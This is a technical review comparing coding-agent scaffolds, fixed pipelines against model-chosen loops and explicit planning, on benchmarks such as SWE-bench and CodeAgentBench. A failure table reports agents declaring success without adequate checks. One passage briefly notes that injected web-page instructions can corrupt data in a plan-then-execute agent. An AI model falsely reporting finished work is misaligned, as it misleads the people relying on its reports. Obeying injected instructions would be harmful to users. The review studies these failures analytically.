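Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on HumanEval's 164 standalone problems with four of the models. The figures below are pass rates rather than counts of problems solved, because several, such as CodeLLaMA's 58.2% under ReAct, do not correspond to a whole number of problems.

| Model | Direct | Rule-based | ReAct | Planning | Function calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
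| GPT-3.5-turbo | 72.6 | 82.3 | 79.3 | 73.8 | 81.1 |
| CodeLLaMA-34B | 51.8 | 59.7 | 58.2 | 54.1 | – |
| WizardCoder-34B | 73.2 | 79.4 | 77.6 | 75.6 | – |
| DeepSeek-33B | 78.7 | 84.8 | 83.5 | 81.1 | – |

Six problems equal 3.7 points here. The rules lead ReAct by 1.3 to 3.0 points, which is again too little to be significant on any one model. Planning's gains of 1.2 to 2.4 points are also too small. The rules' gains of 6.1 to 9.7 points over direct generation are large enough to be significant, unless the scaffold also broke a fair number of correct solutions. Function calling beat ReAct by three problems this time, which supports the view that the two are about equal.

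The second benchmark is useful mainly because its tasks are different. A ranking of the strategies that holds on both benchmarks is less likely to be due to a quirk of numpy-ml, though both use the same models and much of the same prompting.

Together, the two tables also show that CodeAgentBench measures more than the ability to write a function. WizardCoder and GPT-3.5 score about the same on HumanEval without tools (73.2% and 72.6%), but on CodeAgentBench GPT-3.5 solves 20 tasks and WizardCoder solves two. Possible reasons for the gap include the long documentation in the input and the need to write whole classes that fit an existing interface.

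### Which tools produced the gain?

Zhang and colleagues tested which tools mattered by removing one tool at a time from GPT-3.5 with ReAct, which had solved 31 tasks.

| Tool removed | Uses per task before removal | Tasks solved without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code symbol navigation | 2.45 | 23 | −7.9 |
| Documentation reading | 0.84 | 27 | −4.0 |
| Website search | 0.30 | 28 | −3.0 |
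| Code interpreter | 0.22 | 30 | −1.0 |
| Format checker | 0.17 | 30 | −1.0 |

Direct generation solved 20 tasks, 11 fewer than ReAct. Without symbol navigation, ReAct's gain fell from 11 tasks to three. That loss of eight tasks is the only one in the table that could be statistically significant. The losses from removing each tool add up to 17 tasks, more than the total gain, so they are not separate contributions. Some tasks probably needed two tools together, and some of the smaller differences may be noise.

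GPT-3.5 most likely gained mainly from seeing the repository's code. Symbol navigation made it especially easy to see which names the current file defined, because the model could list them by calling `SymbolSearch` without an argument.

GPT-3.5 rarely used the interpreter, so the ablation gives little evidence about the value of running code. At 0.22 uses per task, the model called the interpreter about 22 times over the whole benchmark, so at least 79 of the 101 tasks never involved it. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) describes an extreme case of the same problem. Several controllers were supposed to check a model's answer and replace it when confidence was low, but three of them never replaced an answer in 60 arithmetic decisions, so the comparison could not test the mechanism. Sethi recommends reporting how often a mechanism intervenes alongside its effect on accuracy, as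 CodeAgent does with its usage counts.

The rules take every run to the interpreter stage, so they should have tested the interpreter's value more fully than ReAct did. Yet GPT-3.5 solved only one more task under the rules than under ReAct. More testing may have helped this model little, or it may have helped while the rigid order hurt performance elsewhere. An ablation under the rules would distinguish between these explanations, but the published one covers only ReAct.

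The rules may also owe part of their lead to a useful hint about where to look. In one version of the paper, the navigation stage includes getting the symbols defined in the target's own file. A ReAct model gets these symbols only if it requests them, but a designer could add the hint to a ReAct prompt in one sentence.

### The baseline never saw the repository

CodeAgent's main weakness is its baseline. Under direct generation, the model wrote code from the documentation alone, while all four strategies let it open the repository's source files. The gain over direct generation therefore reflects both access to the code and a strategy for using it. Separating these two effects would require another condition in which the model receives relevant source code in its prompt and answers in one reply.

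Li, Li and colleagues (2024) ran such a condition on a different benchmark, *DevEval*, which has 1,874 functions from 117 Python repositories. The model receives a description of each function and its signature. In one condition it sees no other code, in a second it also sees the code above the function in the same file, and in a third it sees the code both above and below. None of the conditions uses tools or a loop.

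| Model | No other code | Code above | Code above and below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.40 | 47.44 | 53.04 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13.98 | 40.50 | 44.50 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 14.99 | 41.78 | 46.32 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 12.54 | 36.13 | 40.82 |

GPT-4-turbo gained 30 points when given the code above the target function and almost 36 when given the whole file, compared with at most 15.8 points in CodeAgent. Li and colleagues also measured what share of the repository functions, classes and variables used in the reference solution appeared in the model's code. GPT-4-turbo's share rose from 16.85% to 65.06% with the code above, which fits the idea that the model had lacked names and interfaces more than programming skill. About 70% of the dependencies in DevEval are in the same file as the target function.

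*EvoCodeBench* (2024) reports the same kind of effect. Seeing the surrounding file raised GPT-4's pass rate by 104% or 152% in relative terms, depending on how much of the file was shown. In one task the model had to find some cache directories, and without the file it used a field that did not exist.

These gains do not transfer directly to CodeAgentBench. CodeAgent's baseline has less to gain because it already gets documentation of the class and its parameters, while DevEval's gets a short description. CodeAgentBench also includes whole classes, whose dependencies may be spread over more files. Still, GPT-4-turbo would probably have recovered a large part of its 16 tasks from the target's file alone.

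A tool loop has an advantage when nobody knows in advance which file matters. Li and colleagues report that the average repository has 1.1 million tokens, far more than the context windows of the time could hold. More context can also hurt. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025), which tests agents on filling in missing functions in research code, finds that placing all the relevant code in the context window lowers performance.

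### Later use and criticism

The most informative reuse of CodeAgent is in *GraphCodeAgent* (2025), which runs it as a baseline on 1,825 DevEval tasks alongside simpler methods that retrieve code once and then generate the answer. One of these methods, embedding retrieval, turns the task description and each piece of repository code into vectors and selects the code whose vectors are closest to the description's.

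| Method | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 17.24 | 14.95 |
| Keyword retrieval (BM25) | 27.07 | 36.60 |
| CodeAgent | 28.66 | 33.09 |
| Embedding retrieval | 40.43 | 39.34 |
| *GraphCodeAgent*'s own system | 58.14 | 54.74 |

CodeAgent still outperforms direct generation on new tasks and newer models, by 11.4 and 18.1 points. But embedding retrieval, which uses no agent loop, beats CodeAgent by 11.8 points on GPT-4o and 6.3 on Gemini. *GraphCodeAgent* attributes this to CodeAgent's search, which matches the target function's name against other names in the repository and so misses related code with a different name.

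With GPT-4o, CodeAgent raised the pass rate from 12.08% to 31.64% on tasks whose dependencies are all in the same file. On the 157 tasks whose dependencies are all in other files, where a search tool should be most useful, it scored 18.04%, slightly below the 18.47% for direct generation. This again suggests that most of CodeAgent's benefit comes from the target's own file.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CodeAgent, since it comes from a paper proposing a competitor. It also gave every method the same number of retrieved pieces of code, which limits an agent that would otherwise keep searching. It includes only one CodeAgent score per model, so it cannot confirm or overturn the ranking of the four strategies.

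The proposed system is itself a ReAct agent, with tools modelled partly on CodeAgent's. In its ablation with GPT-4o, as in CodeAgent's, finding code mattered most. Removing the tool that explores related code lowered the score by 6.31 points, compared with 1.05 for the format checker and 0.29 for web search. The 6.31-point drop is about 115 of the 1,825 tasks, which is much firmer evidence than the drop of eight tasks in CodeAgent's ablation.

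CodeAgent's comparison with commercial products is much weaker. On the 57 numpy-ml tasks, CodeAgent solved 22 with GPT-4 and 17 with GPT-3.5, while GitHub Copilot solved 8, Amazon CodeWhisperer 5 and AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent running on GPT-4, 2. Zhang and colleagues ran the products by hand with default settings, allowed fewer than three human interactions per task with the completion tools, and acknowledge that the comparison is not rigorous. It also used Copilot and CodeWhisperer in an unusual way, since they were built to complete code as a programmer types. The breakdown by difficulty is more useful than the ranking. With GPT-4, CodeAgent solved 17 of the 22 easy tasks and 5 of the 35 hard ones. Most of its successes were short functions with few dependencies, the tasks least like the repository work it was designed for.

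It is also unclear how much memorisation affected the results, since all five repositories were public before the models were trained. Zhang and colleagues report only a slight effect in preliminary experiments and say that more experiments are needed.

*A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (2025) lists CodeAgentBench among the field's benchmarks, but the four-way comparison does not seem to have been repeated on it. Limited access may be part of the reason. The zkcpku account's *CodeAgentBench* on Hugging Face has a display folder for numpy-ml but none for the other four repositories. Later studies have mostly moved to larger benchmarks, where they compare fixed and model-chosen steps in different scaffolds.

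## Is it better to fix the steps in advance or let the model choose them?

On repository tasks, most recent models do better when they choose their own steps. In 2024, the evidence favored fixed steps. CodeAgent's fixed rules only slightly outperformed ReAct, but two other scaffolds from that year, Agentless and AutoCodeRover, matched or beat agent loops on real GitHub issues at a fraction of the cost. A fixed pipeline can still do better today if the model doesn't suit the loop or every task needs the same steps.

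### How Agentless works

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether fixing a software issue needs an autonomous agent at all. In their pipeline the model answers a set series of questions, and ordinary code decides what to do with the answers. The first three stages locate the fault, the fourth writes patches, and the last two validate the patches and select one:

1. The model reads the issue and a tree of the repository's file names, then names the files most likely to need changes. A separate embedding search compares the issue with pieces of code. The scaffold combines the two lists and keeps three files.
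2. The model sees a skeleton of these files, with the headers of classes and functions but not their contents, and lists the relevant ones.
3. The model reads the full code of the listed classes and functions and picks the places to edit. The scaffold asks this question four times and keeps all four answers.
4. For each answer, the model sees the chosen code with ten lines of context on either side and writes ten patches. Each patch consists of a passage to find and a passage to put in its place.
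5. The model writes 40 tests that try to reproduce the bug. The scaffold runs them on the unrepaired code, discards those that do not show the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest.
6. The scaffold runs the repository's existing tests on all 40 patches, leaving out tests that the model expects a correct fix to change. It keeps the patches that break the fewest tests, then drops any that fail the new test, unless they all do. A majority vote decides among the remaining patches, ignoring differences in spacing and comments.

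The first three stages shrink the model's input from an average of 3,424 lines in the three files to 698 in the relevant classes and functions, and then to about 200 in each final set of locations. But each stage also drops some of the right code. The places the developers edited were still selected for 81.7% of issues after the first stage, 58.3% after the second and about 49% after the third. A fix elsewhere sometimes works. Otherwise the issue goes unsolved, because no later stage can go back for a file that the first one missed.

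### The 2024 case against agent loops

Xia and colleagues raised several objections to agent loops. A model can easily misuse a tool with a complicated format, and each misuse requires another model call. The model also has so many possible actions that it can pursue unhelpful ones, and after 30 or 40 steps a developer can hardly tell where it went wrong. Models of the time were also bad at filtering out misleading information, so one early mistake could ruin all the later steps.

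The results supported fixing the steps in advance. With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (32.0%) at an average cost of $0.70 per task. SWE-agent, a loop with its own commands for viewing and editing files, solved 55 with the same model at $2.53 per task. No open-source scaffold scored higher than Agentless at the time, but several commercial systems did, and the best solved 43.0%.

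Part of Agentless's lead came from having 40 patches to choose from, which has little to do with the order of the stages. A majority vote alone would have solved 77 tasks. Adding the existing tests raised this to 81, and adding the new tests raised it to 96. A perfect selector would have solved 126, the number of tasks with at least one correct patch. SWE-agent submitted the result of a single trajectory and might also have gained from several attempts and a good way to choose among them. Still, the majority vote's 77 is well above SWE-agent's 55, so selection by tests does not explain the whole gap.

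Xia and colleagues also found that the commercial agents did better than Agentless when an issue gave no clue about where the fault was. They attributed this to the agents' ability to search the code with more complex tools.

Fixed pipelines did not keep their advantage over loops for long. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 50.8% on SWE-bench Verified in an Agentless-style pipeline with 40 patches and 40 tests, and 49.0% in a SWE-agent loop with a single attempt. In *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1*, Neubig and Wang report 53% for the same model in their own loop. With a better model, a single attempt in a loop did about as well as generating 40 patches and selecting one.

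### AutoCodeRover's middle way

*AutoCodeRover* (Zhang and Fan, 2024) lets the model direct the search within fixed stages. In the first stage, the model can use seven functions to find a class, a method or a piece of code, either across the codebase or in a particular part of it. In each round, it chooses which searches to run and receives the results. The search ends when the model marks the results as sufficient, or after ten rounds. In the second stage, the model writes the patch, with up to three attempts to produce one that applies to the file and has valid syntax.

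One task is to make Django, a Python web framework, include the rejected value in an error message from a form field called `ModelChoiceField`. In the first round, the model looked up this class, a similar class called `ModelMultipleChoiceField`, and a method called `clean`. `ModelChoiceField` had no `clean` method, but the search showed that it had `validate` and `to_python`. The model read both in the second round, saw that `to_python` raised the error, and chose it as the place to edit. Neither method was named in the issue, so the second search depended on the results of the first.

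With GPT-4, AutoCodeRover solved 57 tasks in SWE-bench Lite at $0.43 each, and SWE-agent solved 54 at $2.51 each. AutoCodeRover solved 26 tasks that SWE-agent missed, and SWE-agent solved 23 that AutoCodeRover missed. The pass rates did not differ significantly (exact McNemar test, p = 0.78), but AutoCodeRover cost about a sixth as much.

The restriction was a drawback on the 23 tasks that only SWE-agent solved. AutoCodeRover failed on them mainly because the model requested searches that did not exist, such as `search_file`, and did not always find a valid alternative after the error message. With a command shell, the model could have looked for the file another way.

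### Six scaffolds and three models

These early comparisons mostly took the competitors' scores from leaderboards and papers. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, ran everything themselves. They tested six scaffolds with each of three open-weight models on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, making 1,800 runs in total. Each model fits on a single H100 graphics processor. Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time, GLM-4.7-Flash has 30 billion and also uses about 3 billion, and Devstral-Small has 24 billion and uses them all.

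Because there were 100 tasks, each number in the model columns is both a count and a pass rate.

| Scaffold | Who chooses the steps | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small | Total of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Model | 63 | 42 | 54 | 159 |
| OpenCode | Model | 61 | 51 | 44 | 156 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Model | 57 | 49 | 22 | 128 |
| SWE-agent | Model | 22 | 51 | 31 | 104 |
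| Agentless | Scaffold | 39 | 23 | 17 | 79 |
| AutoCodeRover | Scaffold sets the stages, model directs the search | 19 | 28 | 27 | 74 |

The four loops have the four highest totals. OpenHands beat Agentless by 24 tasks with Qwen3-Coder-Next, 19 with GLM-4.7-Flash and 37 with Devstral-Small. All three differences are significant at the 5% level, even if the two scaffolds solved as few of the same tasks as the totals allow. AutoCodeRover, which falls between the two approaches, has the lowest total, though only by five tasks.

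But the loops also differ greatly from one another. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, SWE-agent solved 22 tasks and Agentless, the fixed pipeline, solved 39. This difference is also significant, with a p-value of at most about 0.04 no matter how many tasks both solved. Switching from Agentless to SWE-agent would therefore have lowered the score by 17 points, while switching to OpenHands would have raised it by 24. The 41-point gap between the two loops is larger than the gap between either loop and Agentless.

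SWE-agent tied for first place when running GLM-4.7-Flash, and Qwen3-Coder-Next has the highest score in the table, so neither a bad scaffold nor a weak model is enough to explain the 22. Qwen3-Coder-Next's developers, in a report that Zhao and colleagues cite, say it solves between 70.6% and 71.3% of SWE-bench Verified in three different scaffolds. They used all 500 tasks and different settings, but such a narrow range suggests that the 22 is due in good part to how this particular pairing was set up.

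### How the runs failed

Zhao and colleagues sorted all 1,100 failed runs into five types. They applied the definitions in the order shown and gave each run the first label that fitted.

| Type of failure | What happened | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange breakdown | A tool call, the test environment or the submission failed, and the run did not recover | 82 |
| No progress or exhausted budget | The run stalled, repeated useless actions or reached a limit before finishing a fix | 386 |
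| Wrong location | The patch changed none of the files in the developers' fix | 129 |
| Insufficient validation | The model declared success without adequate checks, or ignored results that contradicted it | 141 |
| Wrong or incomplete fix | The patch changed at least one of the right files but failed the tests | 362 |

Lack of progress explains the SWE-agent result, accounting for 95% of the failures with Qwen3-Coder-Next, or about 74 of the 100 runs. The median run took 169 model calls. Lack of progress made up a smaller share of the same model's failures in AutoCodeRover (64%), OpenCode (51%) and OpenHands (32%). Its share was also smaller when SWE-agent ran GLM-4.7-Flash (35%) and Devstral-Small (25%).

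Agentless can hardly stall, because its median run had only four model calls. The lowest share of no-progress failures for any Qwen3-Coder-Next pairing was 3%, almost certainly with Agentless. Agentless's failures tend to fall into categories further down the table. With Devstral-Small, 41% of them were due to insufficient validation, compared with 24% in OpenHands and 12% in mini-SWE-agent. Half of mini-SWE-agent's failures with this model had already been labelled no-progress, so its lower percentage doesn't show that its runs were more careful.

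The labels are approximate. Two Claude models assigned them independently and agreed on 784 of the 1,100 runs, and a further Claude review settled the rest. The gap between 95% and 32% should remain even if a fair number of labels are wrong, but a difference of a few points might not.

### Was the comparison fair to the pipelines?

Zhao and colleagues ran Agentless without two of its main strengths. They had it write one patch instead of 40 and left out its test-based validation, which makes the 41% figure for insufficient validation less surprising.

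Results from Kimi-Dev, a model by Yang and colleagues, give a rough idea of how much the missing parts add. In an Agentless-style pipeline, it scored 48.0% on SWE-bench Verified with one patch and one test, and 60.4% with 40 of each. A single patch leaves nothing to select, so the 12.4-point difference is close to the gain from the parts that the 2026 comparison removed. It probably overestimates the gain for other models, because Kimi-Dev was trained to write both patches and tests. Adding 12.4 points to each Agentless score would still leave Agentless behind OpenHands with all three models, but would put it ahead of mini-SWE-agent with Devstral-Small.

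AutoCodeRover ran without its regression-test phase, so its total of 74 may also be too low. All scaffolds shared a limit of 262,144 output tokens per run, but each also had its own limits on steps or time, and Zhao and colleagues adjusted some of these during the evaluation when runs became too long. These adjustments matter most for runs that ended because they exhausted a budget. With a different limit, some of SWE-agent's runs with Qwen3-Coder-Next might have succeeded, or might only have become more expensive.

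Each pairing had only one run per task, so small differences in the table mean little. The 100 tasks also give small repositories more weight than the full benchmark does, with 33 tasks from Django instead of a proportional 46. The results therefore support conclusions about the versions and settings tested. They are good evidence that loops usually beat a stripped-down pipeline when the model is small, and that a badly matched loop can do much worse than the pipeline.

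### When a pipeline wins

A pipeline can't take extra steps, so it tends to use fewer tokens than a loop. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, Agentless used 0.1 to 0.2 million tokens per solved task, including those spent on failed runs. The loops used between 4.3 and 87.8 million, with the highest figure for SWE-agent with Qwen3-Coder-Next. A pipeline's token use is also easy to predict, even when it generates a full set of patches and tests, because the designer decides how many times to query the model.

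In Agentless, the model also doesn't have to use tools. It only names files, picks functions and writes edits in a simple format. A model can be good at all of this and still be bad at deciding when to search, test or stop. Qwen3-Coder-Next seems to be an example when run in SWE-agent, although it made those decisions much better in OpenHands.

Fixed steps work especially well for narrow, repetitive tasks. *WhatsCode* (2025) describes a system at WhatsApp that repairs lint issues, which are problems reported by an automatic code checker. The software extracts 10 to 20 lines on either side of each reported location, and the model rewrites them. The software then runs the checker, the compiler and some tests before a person reviews the change. The model doesn't need to explore the code because the report already gives the location.

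*Beyond Generalist LLMs* (Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues, 2026) compared a specialised workflow with two general coding agents, Roo and Cline, at turning diagrams of business processes into working software agents. The workflow cut the token cost of generation by more than 95%, and the agents it produced scored 9 to 20 points higher on using exactly the right tools. The workflow was no more reliable than Cline, since both needed 117 attempts to produce 100 working agents. Borman and colleagues wrote the ten test processes themselves, and all ten were deterministic, so this comparison is close to the best case for fixed steps.

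### Why loops overtook pipelines

Most bug reports are less predictable. A failed test may show that the patch changed the wrong function, but Agentless never passes the test result to the model, so the model cannot go back and find the right one.

Yang and colleagues estimated how much a model gains by continuing to work after its first fix. They fine-tuned Kimi-Dev to work in a SWE-agent loop, ran it three times on SWE-bench Verified, and identified the point in each attempt when the model had finished its first fix but had not yet retested it. Stopping there would have given 605 successes in 1,500 attempts. Continuing gave another 113, a gain of 7.5 percentage points. Some of this gain came from writing new tests as well as from rethinking the fix, so it does not measure error recovery alone.

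The gain depends on the model. Yang and colleagues gave the same fine-tuning to the original Qwen2.5-72B, which lacked Kimi-Dev's earlier training. It had 484 successes at the first fix and added 94 more. It also stopped improving after about 50 turns, while Kimi-Dev continued to improve beyond 70. A model that cannot make good use of extra turns gains little from being allowed to take them, and those turns still use compute.

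The teams behind both 2024 scaffolds, AutoCodeRover and Agentless, have since built agents that let the model choose its steps in a loop. Sonar, a code-analysis company, reported in November 2025 that the former AutoCodeRover team's new tool-calling agent solved 75% of SWE-bench Verified at an average cost of $1.26 per issue. In its press release, Sonar contrasts the agent's reasoning with "prescriptive, brittle instructions". *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), from the group behind Agentless, starts with a bash-only interface and lets the model build more tools while it works. The models improved at the same time, so neither change is a controlled experiment, but both teams knew the case for fixed stages well and still chose to give the model more control.

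### Combining fixed stages with a loop

Recent hybrids are designed to keep the fixed steps of a pipeline without getting stuck when an attempt fails. *PatchPilot* (2025) follows a fixed order but adds a stage for refining the patch after validation. It reports costing less than $1 per task and outperforming the open-source methods of the time.

In *Kozuchi Agent*, Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026) put a mini-SWE-agent loop inside eight phases, including reproducing the bug, locating it, fixing it and verifying the patch. Unlike Agentless, the scaffold can return to earlier phases when something fails. They added the phases because agents working freely tended to skip reproducing the bug, investigate the same code twice or change code they had not understood.

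With Qwen3.5-27B, single runs of Kozuchi solved between 334 and 343 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Running it eight times and selecting one patch per task raised this to 374, or 74.8%. To select a patch, the scaffold applies the tests written in each run to the patches from all eight runs. The gain of more than 30 tasks is well documented, but Bahrami and colleagues did not test the agent without its phases, so the value of the phases is unclear.

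*SWE-Doctor* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. It runs tests that reproduce the bug, then uses the resulting diagnosis to guide an agent. With five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it averaged 75.7% on SWE-bench Verified, against 73.7% for mini-SWE-agent. On SWE-bench Pro it averaged 59.4% against 50.5%, and led with every model, by 1.0 to 14.0 points. The published Pro percentages all fit a sample of 107 tasks, so these leads amount to 1 to 15 tasks. The smallest lead could easily be chance, but a consistent gain with five models suggests that a compulsory diagnosis can help even a strong model on harder tasks.

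The scaffold can also adapt the stages to the issue. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) presents icat-agent, which first checks the quality of the issue description. It sends clear issues straight to repair and validation, which run in parallel, but explores the repository first when an issue is ambiguous. This addresses the weakness that Xia and colleagues found in Agentless, which searches the same way whether or not the issue indicates where to look.

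### Training on a pipeline, working in a loop

Fixed stages may also help when training the model, before it is used in a scaffold. A long trajectory usually gets a single reward at the end, when the patch passes or fails, so it is hard to work out which of its many steps led to the result. In a pipeline, each question needs only one reply, and tests can check a patch as soon as the model has written it.

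Yang and colleagues used this to train Kimi-Dev, starting from Qwen2.5-72B. They first trained it on about 150 billion tokens, much of it from GitHub issues and code changes, then on worked examples of reasoning from another model. Next, they used reinforcement learning on writing patches and tests, with rewards based only on the results of running them. To adapt the model to an agent loop, they fine-tuned it on 5,016 SWE-agent trajectories generated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

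The resulting agent solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt, about the same as the 48.0% that Kimi-Dev had reached in the pipeline with one patch. But the loop needed only ten attempts per task to produce at least one correct solution for 74.0% of tasks, while the pipeline needed 30 to reach 73.8%.

The pipeline training greatly reduced the amount of data Kimi-Dev needed to learn to work in a loop. Kimi-Dev matched the original Qwen model's best single-attempt score after fine-tuning on about 8 million tokens of trajectories, while Qwen had needed about 400 million. Without any fine-tuning on trajectories, however, Kimi-Dev did worse in the loop than an earlier version of itself that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues suspect that this last stage of training had fitted the model too closely to the pipeline's format.

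## Does making an explicit plan help?

An explicit plan helps weak models reach a fix and strong models stop sooner. In the best controlled test so far, a plan that the model kept up to date nearly doubled a small model's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified. With two much stronger models, it cut costs by about 30% and left the pass rate almost unchanged. However, a bad plan can be worse than having no plan.

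### Three ways to plan

A ReAct agent can plan without writing a separate plan. It may reason at one step that it should find the faulty function and then write a test, but that thought is just one more entry in a growing history. *RigorBench* (2026) finds that coding agents rarely write an explicit plan unless told to, and often start coding as soon as they read the task.

A plan written once is more binding. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a design called Plan-then-Execute, in which a planner writes the full list of steps and an executor carries them out. The executor can be a cheaper model, ordinary code, or a ReAct agent that works on one step at a time. Because the agent chooses its actions before it reads any outside text, malicious instructions hidden in a web page cannot add a new action, although they can still corrupt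 the data passed between steps. But the agent will follow a flawed plan to the end unless the scaffold lets it replan.

The third option is a to-do list that the model revises as it works. The scaffold stores the list separately from the history and keeps showing the model the current version. Two studies from September 2026 compared the same scaffold with and without such a list.

### A scaffold with separate switches

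In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a ReAct scaffold that let them change the planning, tool set and history handling independently. They ran it with Nvidia's Nemotron-3 in three sizes (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and with Mistral-Medium-3.5 (128 billion). Each model attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and all 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1, with up to 300 steps per task.

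The study tested 22 settings for each of four models on each of two benchmarks, 176 in total. Twenty of the settings combined five ways of handling the history with four context window sizes, one removed planning, and one used a bash-only interface. The planning comparison always used the full set of tools, a 128,000-token window and the same method of shortening the history, which removes old tool outputs first and summarises only if that isn't enough. Planning might have a different effect with a smaller window or fewer tools.

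When planning is on, the system prompt tells the model to start any task of about three or more steps by calling a tool named `update_plan`. A reminder repeats this if the model has no plan yet. Each item in the plan is pending, in progress or completed, and only one can be in progress at a time. The model must resend the whole plan to change any part of it. The scaffold shows the latest plan before every step but does not add it to the history, so old versions do not pile up.

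Switching planning off removes the planning tool, the instructions and the reminders. The model can still reason before each action, so the experiment compares keeping an updated list with the ordinary reasoning of a ReAct loop, and does not test a plan written once.

The table gives pass rates, with the average cost per task in brackets.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, no plan | SWE-bench Verified, plan | Terminal-Bench 2.1, no plan | Terminal-Bench 2.1, plan |
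|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% ($0.02) | 25.2% ($0.09) | 9.0% ($0.08) | 13.5% ($0.14) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% ($0.25) | 44.0% ($0.34) | 28.1% ($0.38) | 28.1% ($0.28) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% ($3.31) | 65.8% ($2.33) | 46.1% ($2.52) | 44.9% ($2.43) |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% ($4.65) | 68.6% ($3.14) | 39.3% ($3.71) | 37.1% ($2.22) |

Only the 30B model's gain on SWE-bench Verified, 58 more tasks solved, is significant. Fan and colleagues used the exact McNemar test, corrected for multiple comparisons. On Terminal-Bench the largest difference is four tasks, too few to be significant on any split.

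The three larger models never scored higher with a plan than without one. On SWE-bench Verified, they solved 13, 10 and 2 fewer tasks with a plan, but none of these differences is significant. All three models worked on the same tasks with the same planning prompt, so three losses are only weak evidence that planning hurts. One run per task is too few to rule out a loss of a point or two.

On SWE-bench Verified, planning cut costs for the two strongest models, by about 30% for the 550B model and 32% for Mistral. On Terminal-Bench, it saved about 40% for Mistral but only 4% for the 550B model. The 120B model cost 36% more with a plan on SWE-bench Verified and 26% less on Terminal-Bench, so there is no general rule for mid-ability models.

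For the 30B model, planning raised the cost of each solved task from roughly $0.15 to $0.36, including the money spent on failures. That may still be worth paying, but the 120B model without a plan solved 46.6% of the tasks at about $0.54 per solved task, so a user who needs more successes may do better to switch to the larger model.

### What planning changed in the trajectories

Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the purpose of each step on SWE-bench Verified, such as finding the code, fixing it or checking the fix. In a sample covering both benchmarks, its labels matched human labels about 94% of the time.

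The 30B model's median run on SWE-bench Verified lasted 5 steps without a plan and 40 with one. With planning, the share of runs that ended without any edit fell from 68.6% to 27.8%, and the share that never got beyond looking for the code fell from 58.4% to 10.4%.

There is no sign that planning improved the edits themselves. Of the runs that edited the code, about 43% succeeded without planning and 35% with it. The additional runs that made edits with planning probably included harder tasks, so this drop does not mean that planning made the fixes worse. The results suggest that planning helped the small model mainly by keeping it working.

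If so, the contents of the list may hardly matter. A reminder of an unfinished item before every step could keep a weak model going even if the item is badly chosen. This is conjecture, since the experiment had no condition with reminders but no plan. A useful control would be a scaffold that told the model to continue until it had edited and tested something.

The 120B model is an exception to this pattern. With planning, it made 43% more tool calls, but the share of its runs without an edit rose from 15.6% to 24.4%. Planning seems to have added tool calls without leading to a fix more often.

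The two strongest models almost always edited something, with or without a plan. Planning shortened the 550B model's median run from 108 steps to 74, and Mistral's from 68 to 53, mostly by reducing the number of checks after the edit. Pass rates fell by only 2.0 and 0.4 points, so most of those checks must have been redundant.

Fan and colleagues interpret this as better stopping behaviour. A finished list may prompt the model to stop, although they did not test that directly. *FlowPlan* (2026) uses a similar idea. It compares the edited code with the planned changes, which gives the agent an explicit test of whether it has finished. This should reduce repeated inspection and testing.

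On Terminal-Bench, planning lengthened some runs that would have stopped too early and shortened some that would have gone on too long. The 120B model and Mistral became cheaper because the shortening outweighed the lengthening. The reverse was true for the 30B model, whose cost rose by 75%.

### Planning beside four other components

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared planning with other components a designer might add. They started from mini-SWE-agent, which has a single shell tool, and built a modular version called NanoHarness. They then added the components one at a time, and finally all together.

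The experiment used ProgramBench, which has 200 tasks in languages including Rust, Go and Java. In each task, the agent can run an existing program and has to write a new one from scratch that behaves the same way. The score gives credit for each test passed, so the figures below include partial credit for unfinished programs and are not pass rates in the usual sense. The models were Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both with their built-in thinking mode off, and each run had at most 300 steps.

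The last column gives the change in input tokens for Qwen and DeepSeek, in that order.

| Added to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline score) | 42.88 | 45.14 | – |
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 | +8%, +19% |
| To-do planning | small gain | small gain | +21%, +4% |
| Skills: written guides the model can load | gain | larger gain | +13%, +3% |
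| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 | −54%, −77% |
| General subagents | loss | loss | +10%, +52% |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 | +7%, −10% |
| Everything together | +7.37 | +6.21 | +16%, +7% |

The planning component closely resembles the one in the Nemotron experiment. The model can call `todo_write` to keep a list of up to ten items, with at most one in progress. The scaffold returns the list to the model and adds a reminder if the model hasn't updated it for several rounds.

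Planning reduced the number of steps by less than 2% for both models, and Qwen wrote 40% more output. Models may be less likely to run many checks after a small fix when the task is to write a whole program, so a plan would save fewer steps. DeepSeek's output grew by only 0.5%, so it may have made little use of its plan. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

Hu and colleagues report no significance tests, so a small gain on 200 tasks could be due to chance. The larger effects are more informative because they have the same sign and similar size with both models.

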